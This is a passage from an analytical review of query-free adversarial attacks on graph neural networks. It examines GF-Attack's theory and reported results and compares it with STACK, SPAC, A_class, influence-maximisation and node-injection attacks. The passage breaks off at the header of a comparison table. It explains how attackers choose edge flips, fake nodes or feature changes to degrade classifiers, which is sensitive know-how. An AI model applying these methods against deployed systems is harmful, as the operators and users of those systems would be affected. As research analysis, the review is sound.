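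The theorem can be repaired by taking the minimum only over windows up to some smaller size K₀. If none of the counted eigenvalues is exactly −1, each one contributes at most λ_min²/K₀² to f(K₀). The condition then requires K to be at least K₀ / ( |λ_min| (1 − |λ_min|) ), which is never less than 4K₀. For windows up to five on Cora, where λ_min is about −0.971, K must be at least 178 to meet the condition. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a smaller K may still work, but the proof does not cover the small values that Chang and colleagues used.

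### From a high score to a wrong prediction

None of the theorems connects a higher score with a wrong prediction for the target. The target affects only the list of candidate edges, not the loss, which sums the rows of all nodes. The edge between papers a and b therefore gets the same score whichever of the two the attacker wants to misclassify.

The score also doesn't compare the target's features with the new neighbour's. Nettack's effective flips almost always joined nodes that the model had assigned to different classes, and nothing in the GF-Attack formula identifies such pairs. On the path, the score even favoured a link between two papers with a common neighbour. In a citation graph, such papers often share a topic, so linking them might do little harm.

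The first-order formula suggests why the attack could still work. If the target t has a tiny entry in a counted eigenvector, the estimated change from linking it to node b is close to |λ|u_b², which doesn't depend on the target. Since u_b equals v_b/√d_b, it tends to be larger for nodes with few edges. GF-Attack may then attach the same small set of low-degree nodes to many different targets. A GCN gives an edge to such a node a large weight, and a node picked without regard to the target will often belong to another class. This is a conjecture that could be tested by checking the degrees and classes of the nodes GF-Attack attaches, but Chang and colleagues do not report them.

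The GF-Attack paper argues that edges chosen to harm one model often harm others, a property called transferability, because changing an edge changes the eigenvalues of every model's filter. But almost any edge change alters some eigenvalues, including changes that harm no model, so this cannot explain why particular changes do damage across models.

The number of eigenvalues to include is also chosen by trial and error. The AAAI paper gives 128 for all graphs, but Chang, Rong and colleagues (2020) state in *GF-Attack*, the published code, that they used either 128 or half of the eigenvalues to get the paper's results. According to GreatX, reproducing those results takes half of the eigenvalues on Cora and 128 on Citeseer and Pubmed. Half of Cora's eigenvalues is more than a thousand. A set that large may include some that are not negative, in which case the theorems on K would not apply.

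The notes to the published code are also inconsistent about which eigenvalues to use. The example command selects the smallest, while another line refers to the largest. Chang and colleagues encourage users to tune the settings, but a restricted black-box attacker has no predictions or labels to tune against. He would have to fix T and K in advance or tune them on a similar graph whose labels he knows.

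## What GF-Attack achieved in experiments

The evidence that GF-Attack works comes from experiments, not from its theorems. In the AAAI paper, flipping one edge per target node lowered the attacked models' accuracy by 5.3 to 22.1 percentage points, usually a point or two more than the best competing attack. GF-Attack clearly lowers accuracy more than random flips do, but its lead over the other attacks is less certain because Chang and colleagues leave out important details of the tests and some of their figures conflict.

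### The set-up

The main tests used the three citation graphs with 20% of the nodes labelled, one edge flip per target, K = 2 and the 128 smallest eigenvalues. Chang and colleagues measured the damage as the fall in classification accuracy and compared GF-Attack with four other attacks:

- **Random** adds or deletes an edge at random. The figures are averages over ten random seeds.
- **Degree** chooses the edge by the sum of the degrees of its two ends.
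- **RL-S2V**, the attack by Dai and colleagues, learns from the predictions of a GCN.
- **A_class**, the attack by Bojchevski and Günnemann, targets DeepWalk and uses only the edges.

None of the four baselines has the same information as GF-Attack. Random and Degree ignore the features. RL-S2V has predictions and labels, but Dai and colleagues allowed it only to delete edges from citation graphs, and adding an edge usually does more harm. A fairer test would include a simple rule that uses the edges and features, such as linking the target to a paper that has few citations and no words in common with it, but Chang and colleagues did not test one. They also left out Nettack, which uses labels, so their results do not show how much the lack of labels weakens an attack.

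Neither version of the paper gives the number of target nodes. According to *Introduction to Graph Attack with Examples*, part of the documentation for the graph attack library DeepRobust, Zügner and colleagues chose 40 targets for Nettack: the 10 nodes that the model classified correctly by the widest margin, the 10 it classified correctly by the narrowest, and 20 random ones. Chang and colleagues copied Nettack's split of the labels but probably not its targets, because the GCN's accuracy on Cora before the attack was 80.20%, which 40 nodes cannot produce even as an average over ten runs.

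It is also unclear whether each target had its own altered graph or all the flips went into one graph. With 500 targets, a single graph could contain 500 flips, equal to 13% of the number of edges in Citeseer's largest component.

Chang and colleagues also do not state in the AAAI paper whether the GCN and SGC victim models were trained before or after the flip. In an early draft, *The General Black-box Attack Method for Graph Neural Networks*, Chang, Xu and colleagues (2019) announced tests of both evasion and poisoning.

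### Results in the AAAI paper

The table covers eight of the twelve combinations of graph and victim model. The last five columns show how many percentage points each attack reduced the victim model's accuracy by.

| Graph | Victim | Accuracy before | Random | Degree | RL-S2V | A_class | GF-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GCN | 80.20% | 1.90 | 2.21 | 5.20 | 3.62 | 7.06 or 7.60 |
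| Cora | SGC | 78.82% | 1.22 | 4.42 | 5.62 | 2.96 | 6.73 or 9.73 |
| Cora | DeepWalk | 77.23% | 1.76 | 3.08 | 5.24 | 6.29 | 5.31 |
| Cora | LINE | 76.75% | 1.84 | 12.40 | 10.38 | 7.55 | 13.27 |
| Citeseer | GCN | 72.50% | 2.86 | 4.68 | 6.50 | 3.48 | 7.78 |
| Citeseer | DeepWalk | 69.68% | 6.62 | 9.67 | 12.13 | 12.56 | 12.50 |
| Citeseer | LINE | 65.15% | 1.78 | 12.55 | 20.10 | 10.28 | 22.11 |
| Pubmed | GCN | 80.40% | 1.75 | 3.86 | 6.40 | 4.21 | 7.96 |

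Two cells have two values because the published versions differ. The AAAI proceedings have 7.06 for the GCN on Cora and 6.73 for SGC, while the revised preprint has 7.60 and 9.73. Every other figure in the two tables is the same. The preprint may be the later version, since it links to the code and the proceedings do not. The change may therefore be a correction, but Chang and colleagues do not explain it. GF-Attack beats the other four attacks in both cells with either pair of figures.

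GF-Attack did the most damage in ten of the twelve cases. In the other two, A_class did more damage to DeepWalk, by a full point on Cora and by 0.06 on Citeseer. Bojchevski and Günnemann designed A_class for DeepWalk, so DeepWalk is the least surprising model for GF-Attack to lose on.

In the ten cases that GF-Attack won, it led the next best attack by 0.9 to 2.0 points, according to the proceedings' figures. The tables have no confidence intervals, and readers cannot calculate them without the number of targets. If there were 500 targets, the 1.9-point lead over RL-S2V against the GCN on Cora would come from about nine papers, and its standard error would be between 0.6 and 1.6 points, depending on how often the two attacks fool the model on the same papers. Any one of these leads could therefore be partly luck. Ten wins out of twelve are less likely to be due to chance, although the cases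 share graphs and probably targets, so they are not twelve independent tests.

Chang and colleagues may have copied their result for RL-S2V against the GCN on Cora from Dai and colleagues' earlier paper instead of running the attack again. The accuracy of 80.20% before the attack and the drop of 5.20 points both match that paper's figures to one decimal place. If the result was copied, RL-S2V and GF-Attack may have faced different targets and differently trained victim models, and GF-Attack's lead of 1.9 points would mean little.

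In Dai and colleagues' exhaustive search, the best single-edge deletions cut accuracy by 9.4 points from the same starting level. GF-Attack cut it by 7.06 points, three quarters as much, without using any labels or queries. But GF-Attack could also add edges, so the largest drop it could have achieved is probably well above 9.4 points.

These results come from citation graphs with fewer than 20,000 nodes, in which most edges join papers on the same topic. The attacked models were published between 2014 and 2019, and none had a defence, so the results mainly show how vulnerable those models were in their original form.

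### What changed in the 2021 version

Chang and colleagues repeated and extended the tests for the longer version of the paper.

| | AAAI paper | 2021 version |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring formula | One for GCN and SGC, another for DeepWalk and LINE | The GCN formula for every victim |
| Victims | GCN, SGC, DeepWalk, LINE | The same four and ChebyNet |
| Timing | Not stated | Poisoning for all victims, and evasion for GCN, SGC and ChebyNet on Cora and Citeseer |
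| DeepWalk's training | Window of 5, 5 random draws per pair, 128 largest singular values | Window of 5, 1 random draw per pair, 32 numbers per node |
| Tests of depth | GCN and SGC with 2 to 5 layers | Also DeepWalk with windows of 1 to 5 |
| Tests with several flips | GCN and SGC on Cora | All victims on Cora |
| Running time | Citeseer | All three graphs |

Under poisoning, GF-Attack did the most damage in 14 of 15 cases. The exception was again DeepWalk on Citeseer, where it caused a drop of 12.38 points and A_class caused a drop of 13.24. On Cora, GF-Attack now did more damage to DeepWalk than A_class did, with a drop of 9.95 points compared with 8.63. Under evasion, GF-Attack did the most damage in all six cases. The next table compares the two settings and lists the best of the other attacks in each case.

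| Graph | Victim | GF-Attack, poisoning | Best other attack, poisoning | GF-Attack, evasion | Best other attack, evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GCN | 5.56 | 4.10 (RL-S2V) | 4.76 | 3.25 (RL-S2V) |
| Cora | SGC | 7.09 | 6.54 (A_class) | 5.23 | 4.59 (Degree) |
| Cora | ChebyNet | 9.10 | 8.10 (A_class) | 4.54 | 4.18 (RL-S2V) |
| Citeseer | GCN | 8.47 | 5.42 (A_class) | 4.14 | 2.71 (Degree) |
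| Citeseer | SGC | 9.04 | 6.14 (A_class) | 5.33 | 3.80 (RL-S2V) |
| Citeseer | ChebyNet | 8.06 | 5.96 (A_class) | 4.96 | 3.67 (A_class) |

GF-Attack lowered each victim model's accuracy by 0.8 to 4.6 points more under poisoning than under evasion. Chang and colleagues conclude that altered edges also mislead a model while it trains. This is puzzling because a single flipped edge should hardly affect the training of these models. The gap would make more sense if the flips for all targets went into one graph before the victim trained on it. However, random flips lowered the GCN's accuracy on Citeseer slightly less under poisoning (1.57 points) than under evasion (1.73), and hundreds of random flips in one graph should also have harmed training somewhat.

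The evasion results matter most for judging the method, because Chang and colleagues derived the attack for a model with fixed weights. In that setting, choosing the edge with GF-Attack lowered accuracy by 4.1 to 5.3 points, compared with 1.1 to 1.9 for random flips, a difference of about 2.5 to 3.5 points in each case.

The GCN on Cora lost 7.06 or 7.60 points in the AAAI paper but only 5.56 under poisoning and 4.76 under evasion in the 2021 version, although the scoring formula for a GCN is the same. Chang and colleagues do not explain the difference. They write that they combined the AAAI results with new ones, and some figures do appear in both papers. The GCN on Cora lost 2.21 points under Degree in both the AAAI paper and the later evasion test, which suggests that the AAAI result was for evasion. Under Random, the GCN lost 1.90 and SGC 1.22 in the AAAI paper, but the GCN lost 1.22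 and SGC 1.90 in the later evasion test, so one of the two tables probably has these figures in the wrong columns.

The accuracies before the attack are a bigger problem. All three for LINE are identical in both versions, and so are those for DeepWalk on Cora (77.23%) and Pubmed (78.69%), although Chang and colleagues report different training settings for DeepWalk. Training with new settings would almost certainly have changed the second decimal place, so they may have kept the old accuracies and subtracted the new results from them. This would add the same error to the loss from every attack on that victim, making the sizes of the losses wrong without changing the ranking of the attacks.

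In the AAAI paper, a random flip lowered DeepWalk's score on Citeseer by 6.62 points, more than twice the drop for any other victim model. In the 2021 version, the drop was 1.44 points. The difference of about five points is larger than any lead GF-Attack had over the next best attack.

The scoring formulas are also hard to compare. On Cora, GF-Attack lowered LINE's score by 13.27 points with the formula for LINE and by 9.74 with the GCN formula. This gap may not mean that knowing the victim's type helps, because the loss from Degree, which uses no such formula, shrank even more between the two versions, from 12.40 points to 4.59. For DeepWalk on Cora, the GCN formula did better, with a loss of 9.95 points compared with 5.31. The two versions do support the claim that the GCN formula can harm DeepWalk and LINE, as it did on all three graphs.

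In both versions, Chang and colleagues write that the attack works much better on LINE than on DeepWalk, and suggest that random walks make DeepWalk more resistant. The AAAI results fit this claim, but in the 2021 version DeepWalk lost more than LINE on Cora (9.95 points versus 9.74) and Citeseer (12.38 versus 10.91), and LINE lost more only on Pubmed.

### Deeper models and more flips

Chang and colleagues tested different values of K against GCN and SGC models with two to five layers. Every K did damage at every depth, so the attacker does not seem to need the right K, at least on Citeseer.

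They also report that SGC was easier to attack than GCN, always in the AAAI paper and in most settings in the 2021 version. They suspect that the non-linear step between a GCN's layers makes it more robust. Their main AAAI results for two-layer models on Citeseer do not support this, since the GCN lost 7.78 points of accuracy and SGC only 6.19. SGC ended with lower accuracy (63.5% against 64.7%), but it had started 2.8 points lower. The later results fit the conjecture better. SGC lost more than GCN on all three graphs under poisoning and on both graphs under evasion, though the difference on Pubmed was only 0.14 points.

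The attack did more damage to DeepWalk as the window grew from 2 to 5. Chang and colleagues explain that with a larger window, more distant nodes help determine the target's vector.

In tests on Cora with several flips per target, all the attacks did more damage as the budget grew, and GF-Attack stayed ahead at every budget even though it chooses all the flips at once. Chang and colleagues did not run this test on Citeseer or Pubmed.

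The 2021 version also extends the timings from Citeseer to all three graphs, and GF-Attack was again much faster than A_class and RL-S2V.

### The published code and independent tests

Chang and colleagues adapted their published code from Nettack's. The paper and the notes to the code give different numbers of eigenvalues to use, so someone who follows the paper may get different results on Cora. If Chang and colleagues chose between 128 and half of the eigenvalues by seeing which did more damage, the published losses are slightly higher than those an attacker who cannot make that choice would cause.

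The GreatX library includes GF-Attack along with several other attacks, such as Metattack. This makes independent tests easier, but a working implementation doesn't measure how much damage the attack does. Xu and colleagues, who were not part of the original group, did test GF-Attack, but they have a competing method.

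## Other attacks that need no queries

GF-Attack is one of several attacks that never query the victim model. The others target the training loss of DeepWalk, the eigenvalues of the whole graph, or the number of nodes that a few altered nodes can influence. They also differ in what the attacker must know, and some require labels, which the restricted black-box attacker of Chang and colleagues does not have.

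### Raising DeepWalk's training loss

Bojchevski and Günnemann published the first-order formula for eigenvalues that GF-Attack also uses. Their general attack aims to spoil the vectors of all nodes, whatever task the vectors later serve. When DeepWalk compresses its matrix into K numbers per node, the best possible result keeps the K largest singular values, and the rest make up the training loss:

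loss = √( σ²_(K+1) + σ²_(K+2) + … + σ²_n ).

The attacker looks for the flips that raise this loss most. The formula already assumes perfect training, so the attacker can compare altered graphs without training DeepWalk on each one. This removes the nested optimisation problem of poisoning.

Like Qiu and colleagues, Bojchevski and Günnemann leave out the entrywise logarithm. They estimate each singular value as (1/d_min) · |λ + λ² + … + λ^T|, where λ is an eigenvalue of the altered graph, T is the window size and d_min is the smallest degree. The same expression, up to a constant, appears in GF-Attack's score for DeepWalk. But they re-sort the estimates by size for every candidate flip, so their sum always covers the smallest estimates, whereas GF-Attack always sums over the lowest eigenvalues. They do not use node features.

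Leaving out the logarithm did little harm in practice. For 20,000 random candidate flips on Cora with 32-dimensional embeddings, the estimated loss had a correlation of 0.90 with the actual loss, which includes the logarithm. A simpler gradient-based estimate had a correlation of only 0.11.

To delete edges, the attacker sets aside one edge per node, so that no node loses all its links, and scores the rest. To add edges, he scores 20,000 randomly drawn pairs of unlinked nodes. He then makes the highest-scoring changes all at once. On PolBlogs, a network of 1,222 political blogs, adding 6% more edges lowered classification performance by more than 23%. The attack still did damage when half of the nodes were off limits. Unlike Nettack's changes, the 1,000 highest-scoring changes on Cora involved nodes of low, medium and high degree, so an operator could not spot them by degree alone.

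Deleting 250 edges from Cora, 3.1% of its edges, also harmed models the attack was not designed for. DeepWalk's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell by 3.6% or 4.0%, depending on how DeepWalk was trained, and a GCN's fell by 3.3%. However, a simple rule that deletes the most central edges cut the GCN's score by 6.3% with 250 deletions and by only 0.6% with 500. A drop that shrinks so much when twice as many edges are deleted is mostly noise, so the evidence that the attack transfers to the GCN on Cora is weak. On Citeseer, the attack cut the GCN's score by 8.6% with 500 deletions, compared with 1.4% for the simple rule.

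### A_class and its need for labels

A_class comes from the same paper but has a different objective. Chang and colleagues compared GF-Attack with it. A_class reads only the graph's edges but also needs the correct classes of labelled nodes, including the target's.

1. He computes vectors for the clean graph and trains a logistic regression on them. In practice he trains ten and averages their results.
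2. For every possible flip at the target, he estimates the target's new vector from the first-order changes in the eigenvalues and eigenvectors.
3. He feeds this vector to the classifier and calculates the margin, which is the probability of the correct class minus that of the most probable other class.
4. He makes the flips with the lowest margins.

Step 2 includes the eigenvectors, which GF-Attack leaves unchanged. Estimating them requires one large matrix computation for all flips, which took a few minutes on the graphs tested. Step 3, which has no equivalent in GF-Attack, ties the score to a wrong prediction for the target.

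When allowed three more edge flips than the target node has neighbours, A_class caused DeepWalk to misclassify 77.9% of Cora's nodes on average, compared with 33.6% for random flips. This budget is enough to replace a node's whole neighbourhood, so some of the changed predictions may be reasonable.

If Chang and colleagues ran A_class in its published form, it had labels that GF-Attack lacked, which makes A_class's narrow wins on DeepWalk less impressive.

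### Changing the spectrum of the whole graph

Two later attacks drop both the labels and the embedding loss and simply try to change the graph's filter as much as possible. Xu and colleagues call theirs STACK, short for strict black-box attack. They start from a filter meant to stand for several model families at once:

S = D^(-α) A D^(α−1).

Here A includes an edge from every node to itself, and α lies between 0 and 1. With α = 1/2, S is the matrix that GCN uses, and with α = 1 it is the matrix of random-walk probabilities. The attacker wants to maximise ‖S′^k − S^k‖_F, the size of the change in the k-step filter, but this depends on α, which an attacker who doesn't know the model cannot set.

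The eigenvalues of S, however, are the same for every α. Xu and colleagues therefore maximise a lower bound that contains only eigenvalues:

| √(Σ λ′_i^(2k)) − √(Σ λ_i^(2k)) |.

On three real graphs, the correlation between their estimate of this bound and the original objective was between 0.85 and 0.91.

The attacker samples 20,000 node pairs, estimates the bound for each flip with the first-order formula, and makes the single best flip. The attacker then updates the eigenvalues and eigenvectors before choosing the next flip, a step GF-Attack skips. Because each update adds error to the estimates, the attacker recalculates the exact values whenever a measure of the accumulated error passes a threshold.

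All the reported experiments use k = 1, which makes the eigenvalues unnecessary. The sum of the squared eigenvalues of S equals the sum of 1/(d_i d_j) over all ordered pairs of linked nodes, counting each node as linked to itself. On the path 1–2–3–4 this sum is 1.611. After any flip, an attacker can update it exactly using the degrees of the two nodes and their neighbours. With k = 1, the quantity STACK attacks therefore depends only on the degrees of linked nodes. Flips at nodes with few neighbours change the sum most, because 1/(d_i d_j) changes little when the degrees are large.

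Lin and colleagues' attack, SPAC, maximises the spectral distance described earlier. Every change in an eigenvalue adds to this distance, whereas in STACK's bound a rise in one squared eigenvalue can cancel a fall in another.

The exact version of SPAC decomposes an n × n matrix in every step of its search, which takes time proportional to n³. The faster version, SPAC-approx, tracks only the 128 lowest-frequency and 64 highest-frequency eigenvalues. It computes them exactly in every tenth step and estimates their changes in between, so the time per step grows only with n². On Cora, this cut the running time from 213 to 75 seconds, while GF-Attack took 67. On BlogCatalog, a social network of 5,196 users, it cut the time from 353 to 147 seconds, while GF-Attack took 132.

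### Different objectives, different edges

If an attacker can add either the edge 1–3 or the edge 1–4 to the four-node path, the better choice depends on the objective. The table uses exact eigenvalues after each flip.

| Quantity to maximise | Add 1–3 | Add 1–4 | Preferred flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| GF-Attack's GCN score (K = 2, smallest eigenvalue only, without the feature factor) | 0.0054 | 0 | 1–3 |
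| DeepWalk loss without the logarithm (window 2, two numbers per node) | 1.27 | 0 | 1–3 |
| SPAC's spectral distance | 0.384 | 0.707 | 1–4 |
| Change in STACK's filter (α = 1/2, k = 1) | 0.472 | 0.548 | 1–4 |
| STACK's lower bound (k = 1) | 0.112 | 0.115 | 1–4 |

SPAC ranks the flip 1–4 first because both middle eigenvalues of the resulting ring are 0. But for DeepWalk with a window of 2, the response λ + λ² is zero for every eigenvalue except 1, so two numbers per node reproduce the matrix exactly and the loss falls to zero. By the measure of Bojchevski and Günnemann, this flip makes the embedding easier to compute.

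GF-Attack and the DeepWalk attack measure damage by how badly a low-rank copy represents the perturbed graph, while SPAC and STACK measure it by how much the perturbed graph differs from the original, in any direction. None of the five quantities depends on whether paper 1 is misclassified. STACK's bound is nearly the same for the two flips, so a small estimation error could reverse its choice.

A graph with four nodes exaggerates such conflicts, and the rankings may overlap more on a large graph. Lin et al. and Xu et al. compared GF-Attack with their own attacks on larger graphs.

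### Tests against GF-Attack

Chang and colleagues designed GF-Attack to flip one or a few edges at a chosen node, but in both comparisons the attacker changes a share of all edges to lower accuracy across the graph. Xu and colleagues adapted GF-Attack by scoring flips across the graph with the GCN formula and making the highest-scoring ones. They allowed 10% of the edges to change and tested the attacks on GCN, node2vec (DeepWalk with biased walks) and label propagation (which spreads known labels along the edges). The table gives the fall in macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over all classes), in percentage points, for two of these victims. Telecom is the network of China Telecom users described earlier.

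| Graph | Victim | Random flips | DeepWalk attack | GF-Attack | STACK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | GCN | 1.97 | 0.85 | 1.34 | 5.27 |
| Cora-ML | node2vec | 6.37 | 3.25 | 5.76 | 8.29 |
| Citeseer | GCN | 2.02 | 0.21 | 1.36 | 3.98 |
| Citeseer | node2vec | 7.47 | 2.54 | 6.45 | 9.32 |
| PolBlogs | GCN | 1.91 | 0.01 | 1.15 | 5.32 |
| PolBlogs | node2vec | 3.01 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 3.79 |
| Telecom | GCN | 1.90 | 0.97 | 1.90 | 4.24 |
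| Telecom | node2vec | 4.95 | 3.01 | 5.01 | 6.88 |

Across the twelve combinations of graph and victim, STACK lowered the score by 6.2 points on average, random flips by 4.1 and GF-Attack by 3.4. GF-Attack did less damage than random flips in eight cases, the same in one and more in three.

This is a poor result for GF-Attack, but it doesn't contradict the targeted tests, where its flips did much more damage than random flips at the same node. The adaptation may be the cause. If the highest-scoring edges are at the same few low-degree nodes, most of the flips fall in a small part of the graph. Random flips are spread across the graph, and in a sparse graph nearly all of them add edges, usually between nodes of different classes. Xu and colleagues don't report where GF-Attack's flips fell, so this explanation is a guess.

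They suggest that GF-Attack and the DeepWalk attack do badly because these attacks don't know the type of the victim model. That cannot be the whole reason, because GF-Attack used its GCN formula and still did less damage to GCN than random flips did on three of the four graphs.

A simplified version of STACK, which scores all flips once and never updates the eigenvalues, works the same way as GF-Attack but with a different objective. On Cora-ML, it lowered GCN's score by 4.03 points, compared with 1.34 for GF-Attack. Updating the eigenvalues and re-scoring the flips lowered it by another 1.24 points. Most of STACK's lead in this test therefore comes from its objective, and a smaller part from choosing flips one at a time.

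Xu and colleagues also attacked two models that classify whole graphs, such as proteins, by changing 20% of the edges. STACK lowered macro-F1 by 29.5 points on average, the figure highlighted in their abstract, while random flips lowered it by 26.0 points. The models were so fragile at this budget that the choice of edges mattered little.

GF-Attack did better in the tests by Lin and colleagues, who attacked a two-layer GCN by changing 5% of the edges. The table gives the share of test nodes that the model misclassified.

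| Graph | Timing | No attack | Random flips | GF-Attack | SPAC-approx | SPAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | Evasion | 18.4% | 18.9% | 19.8% | 21.2% | 22.0% |
| Citeseer | Evasion | 29.5% | 30.1% | 31.1% | 30.5% | 31.4% |
| PolBlogs | Evasion | 12.8% | 15.3% | 17.9% | 20.8% | 21.2% |
| BlogCatalog | Evasion | 27.6% | 28.0% | 33.3% | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Cora | Poisoning | 18.4% | 18.9% | 19.5% | 21.5% | 22.2% |
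| Citeseer | Poisoning | 29.5% | 30.9% | 30.6% | 32.2% | 33.8% |
| PolBlogs | Poisoning | 12.8% | 12.6% | 20.2% | 22.0% | 23.4% |
| BlogCatalog | Poisoning | 27.6% | 27.7% | 33.4% | 45.4% | 47.8% |

GF-Attack did more damage than random flips in seven of the eight cases, and SPAC did more than GF-Attack in all eight. The leads are small on the two citation graphs. On Citeseer under evasion, SPAC beat GF-Attack by 0.3 points, or about three of the 1,000 test nodes, and SPAC's faster version did worse than GF-Attack. In both studies, the attack that did best was the one being proposed, and neither study compared STACK with SPAC.

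Lin and colleagues write that their evasion attacker can query the trained classifier, but SPAC needs no queries because its objective contains no predictions. Only their stronger variants, which add a classification loss to the spectral distance, query the classifier.

These tests also show how much less damage attacks do when they have less information. In poisoning tests on Cora, the strongest variant of Metattack raised misclassification from 18.4% to 42.7%, while SPAC raised it to 22.2%. On Cora-ML, a white-box attack lowered the GCN's macro-F1 by 11.4 points, about twice as much as STACK did. The white-box attack was built around GCN, though, and lowered node2vec's macro-F1 by only 1.4 points, compared with 8.3 for STACK.

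An attacker with labels can also add a spectral term to an ordinary attack. Adding the spectral distance raised the Metattack variant's misclassification rate on Cora from 42.7% to 48.9%, but lowered it on PolBlogs from 47.8% to 47.2%. Adding STACK's bound to Nettack raised the share of misclassified targets on Cora-ML from 53% to 57%, which is about one more node out of 30.

### Changing features instead of edges

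Users of a social network often control their own profiles more easily than their connections. Ma, Ding and Mei (2020) therefore considered an attacker who changes the features of a few nodes but not the edges. Ma, Deng and Mei (2021), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem*, gave this approach a firmer theoretical basis. Both papers limit the number of altered nodes and exclude nodes with very many neighbours. The attacker adds the same vector ε to the features of every altered node, and the problem is to choose those nodes.

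The answer uses the matrix M of random-walk probabilities, with a step from each node to itself allowed. The entry (M^L)_ji is the chance that a walk from node j is at node i after L steps. It also measures how strongly node i's features affect node j's output in an L-layer GCN, provided that the ReLU steps let signals through at random with equal probability. Under this assumption, the model misclassifies node j if the selected nodes together have enough influence on it:

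Σ_(i selected) (M^L)_ji > θ_j.

The threshold θ_j is the lead of the correct class over its strongest rival, divided by how strongly ε pushes the output towards that rival. An attacker without the model's weights cannot calculate θ_j, so Ma and colleagues treat the thresholds as random and maximise the expected number of misclassified nodes. If the thresholds follow a uniform distribution that ends at a, the attacker maximises

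Σ_j min( Σ_(i selected) (M^L)_ji , a ).

The older RWCS attack, from the 2020 paper, ranks nodes by the same sum without the limit a. On the path with L = 2, papers 2 and 3 each have a total influence of 1.19, and papers 1 and 4 each have 0.81. If the attacker has already selected paper 2, RWCS still ranks papers 1 and 4 equally. With a = 0.3, paper 4 adds 0.21 to the objective and paper 1 adds only 0.08, because paper 1 mostly influences papers that paper 2 already influences strongly.

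The objective has diminishing returns, so a node adds less when the attacker has already selected others. This guarantees that repeatedly picking the node that adds the most comes reasonably close to the optimum, which is too hard to compute. The problem resembles viral marketing, where a company gives a product to a few people so that news of it reaches as many others as possible.

Ma and colleagues tested the attack on trained GCN, GAT and JK-Net models (JK-Net combines the vectors of all its layers). The table gives accuracy after the attack when the attacker cannot use roughly the 10% of nodes with the most neighbours. GC-RWCS, the improved attack from the 2020 paper, spreads out the selected nodes by a rule of thumb, and InfMax-Unif uses the formula above.

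| Graph | Victim | No attack | Random nodes | RWCS | GC-RWCS | InfMax-Unif |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GCN | 85.5% | 77.6% | 75.7% | 70.0% | 68.8% |
| Cora | GAT | 87.7% | 71.5% | 69.6% | 57.5% | 55.9% |
| Citeseer | GCN | 75.0% | 69.7% | 69.5% | 60.5% | 60.7% |
| Pubmed | GCN | 85.7% | 79.1% | 78.1% | 70.4% | 69.5% |
| Pubmed | GAT | 85.2% | 72.8% | 71.5% | 55.4% | 53.7% |

Choosing nodes well did about twice as much damage as choosing them at random. Most of this gain came from spreading out the chosen nodes. When the attacker had to avoid roughly the 30% of nodes with the most neighbours, RWCS was no better than random selection in any of the nine combinations of graph and victim. The derivation covers only GCN, but the attack was also effective against GAT, which lost more accuracy than GCN on Cora and Pubmed.

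Ma and colleagues set L to 4 for all victim models, so the attacker does not need to know the number of layers. They also fixed a at 0.01 throughout and found that it had little effect on the results. The attacker needs only the edges to select the nodes.

The vector ε is harder to get without labels. In a real attack it should come from knowledge of the task, such as the fact that age helps to predict income. Such knowledge is not available for the benchmark graphs, so Ma and colleagues trained 20 GCNs, separate from the victims, and changed the 2% of features to which those models were most sensitive. Training these GCNs requires labels. On Cora, applying ε to random nodes lowered accuracy from 85.5% to 77.6%, so much of the attack's effect comes from ε. The published figures therefore describe an attacker who knows more than the edges and features.

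These figures are not comparable with GF-Attack's, because the attacker changes many nodes' features and errors are counted across the graph. A later attack, *GAIM* (2024), also alters the features of a few low-degree nodes to maximise their influence, and is presented as a restricted black-box attack. It can be adapted into two kinds of attack that target particular labels.

### New nodes and a single query

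*PEANUT* (Kohli and Sikdar, 2026) uses an eigenvector for a different kind of change. The attacker cannot change existing edges but can add new nodes to the graph after the victim model has finished training, like someone who opens fake accounts. The attack, PEA, needs only one query, which returns the model's output for every node.

Kohli and Sikdar call this restricted black-box because the attacker sees the output but not the parameters, gradients or training data. They also mistakenly say GF-Attack may use internal representations or confidence scores.

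The derivation uses a two-layer SGC and new nodes whose features are all zero. Such a node contributes nothing of its own. In the first layer it collects the features of the nodes it is linked to, and in the second it passes the mixture back to them. If S_v contains the weights of the new links and H = XΘ, the outputs of the existing nodes change by

S_v S_vᵀ H.

If the squares of the weights may sum to at most Δ², the change is largest when every new node's weights are proportional to u, the main eigenvector of HHᵀ. The output of node i then moves by Δ² u_i (uᵀH), so all outputs shift in the same direction but by different amounts. An attacker without Θ cannot calculate H, so he uses the outputs Z instead, which weakens the attack. He also sets negative weights to zero, because an operator could easily filter them out.

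A large shift doesn't necessarily change any prediction, because the scores of all classes could move together. In tests on SGC, large shifts usually did change predictions once the attacker had added enough nodes. The table shows the drop in accuracy in percentage points. ATDGIA is an older injection attack that has to optimise its new nodes step by step. "Random weights" refers to new nodes whose links have random weights with the same total budget.

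| Graph | Nodes added | ATDGIA | Random weights | PEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 27 (1%) | 2.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Cora | 135 (5%) | 28.3 | 33.3 | 41.6 |
| Citeseer | 33 (1%) | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Citeseer | 166 (5%) | 10.3 | 6.4 | 8.9 |
| Pubmed | 197 (1%) | 0.8 | 7.9 | 6.3 |
| Pubmed | 985 (5%) | 11.4 | 29.4 | 35.5 |

With 1% new nodes, PEA did slightly less damage than random weights on all three graphs. With 5%, it did more damage than random weights, but those were already very harmful on Cora and Pubmed. Apparently, the main weakness is that the victim accepts weighted links to a large part of the graph without checking them, and the eigenvector improves the attack only somewhat. For this reason, Kohli and Sikdar recommend that software check its inputs.

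If the attacker can write directly into the normalised matrix, adding two nodes cuts SGC's accuracy on Cora by 59.2 points. The loss is the same with 27, 135 or 270 nodes. The remaining accuracy of 27.7% and macro-F1 of 6.2% are what a model scores when it puts every paper into one class that contains 27.7% of the test papers, so the attack seems to have disabled the model completely. Writing into the normalised matrix is closer to corrupting a file than to adding fake accounts, since a real account's links would go through the normalisation step.

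Kohli and Sikdar did not include GF-Attack in these tests. It would be hard to compare with their attack, because GF-Attack's budget is a single edge flip and theirs is 135 new nodes with weighted links.

### What the attackers need to know

An attacker can also use a gradient attack such as Metattack with substitutes for the missing information. Zhan and Pei designed their black-box gradient attack, BBGA, to work this way, without the true labels or knowledge of the victim's training set.

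The table compares the attacks by the information their choice of changes depends on.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | Queries | Labels | Node features | Assumption about the victim |
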